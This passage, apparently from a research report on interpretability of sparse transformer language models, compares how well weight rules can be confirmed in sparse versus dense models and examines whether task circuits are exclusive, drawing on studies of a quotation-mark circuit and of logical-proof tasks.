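| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
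| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. But the sparse model's advantage has more than one possible cause. One is that removing a single weight from a dense model usually has very little effect, which makes any rule harder to confirm.

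At least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test. Some of them may have roles that the rules could not express, since most rules looked only at the current token or its neighbours. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. For instance, one unit that responds to numbers had different incoming weights that mattered for numbers with one, two and three digits. This helps explain how the unit works but doesn't establish that it has no other function.

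### Do different tasks use different units?

A small circuit can still share nodes with other circuits. Two tasks could each have a circuit of 12 nodes and share 10 of them, and deleting either circuit would then disable both tasks. In the circuit for quotation marks, the two MLP units and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The other 32 could support other functions. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not. They say that in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

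Ordinary models provide a rough baseline. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that different tasks can reuse the same attention heads and large parts of a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Han and colleagues' measure of overlap, in which 1 means that two circuits are identical. With one search method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method can affect overlap more than the choice of task.

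*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) provides the closest evidence from sparse models. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Some tasks used a single rule, such as combining proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q". Others combined several rules. Sheng and Fu then identified the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its separate rules.

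In a model where 75% of the weights were zero, they switched off these extra nodes. Accuracy on the combined tasks had ranged from 97.5% to 100% across tasks, and it fell to between 29.5% and 94.0%. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The extra nodes are therefore used almost only for combining rules, at least among these tasks. But they had selected nodes outside the single-rule circuits, which made this result more likely, and the model was far less sparse than OpenAI's.

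The full circuits overlapped much more. In the two groups of models that improved most on combined tasks, an average of only 34% and 16% of the nodes in a combined task's circuit lay outside the circuits for its separate rules. This sharing makes sense because a proof that combines two rules has to apply both. It also means that deleting the whole circuit for a combined task would probably hurt performance on the simpler tasks.

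Sheng and Fu also show that measures of overlap can depend heavily on how ties are broken. When they compared the most important attention heads in a dense model and a sparse one, the overlap was 0.67, but many heads had tied scores and they had always broken ties in the same order. When they chose among the tied heads at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. A more direct test of exclusivity would be to delete each task's circuit in turn and measure the damage to all the other tasks. OpenAI has released the weights and circuits for its sparse models, so other researchers can run this test.

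Even a good result on that test would not let researchers choose where a function goes. Entry 985 signals quotation marks in one trained model, but the method does not ensure that it would have the same role in another. To delete the function, researchers would first have to find its circuit in the new model by pruning, which is an uncertain process.
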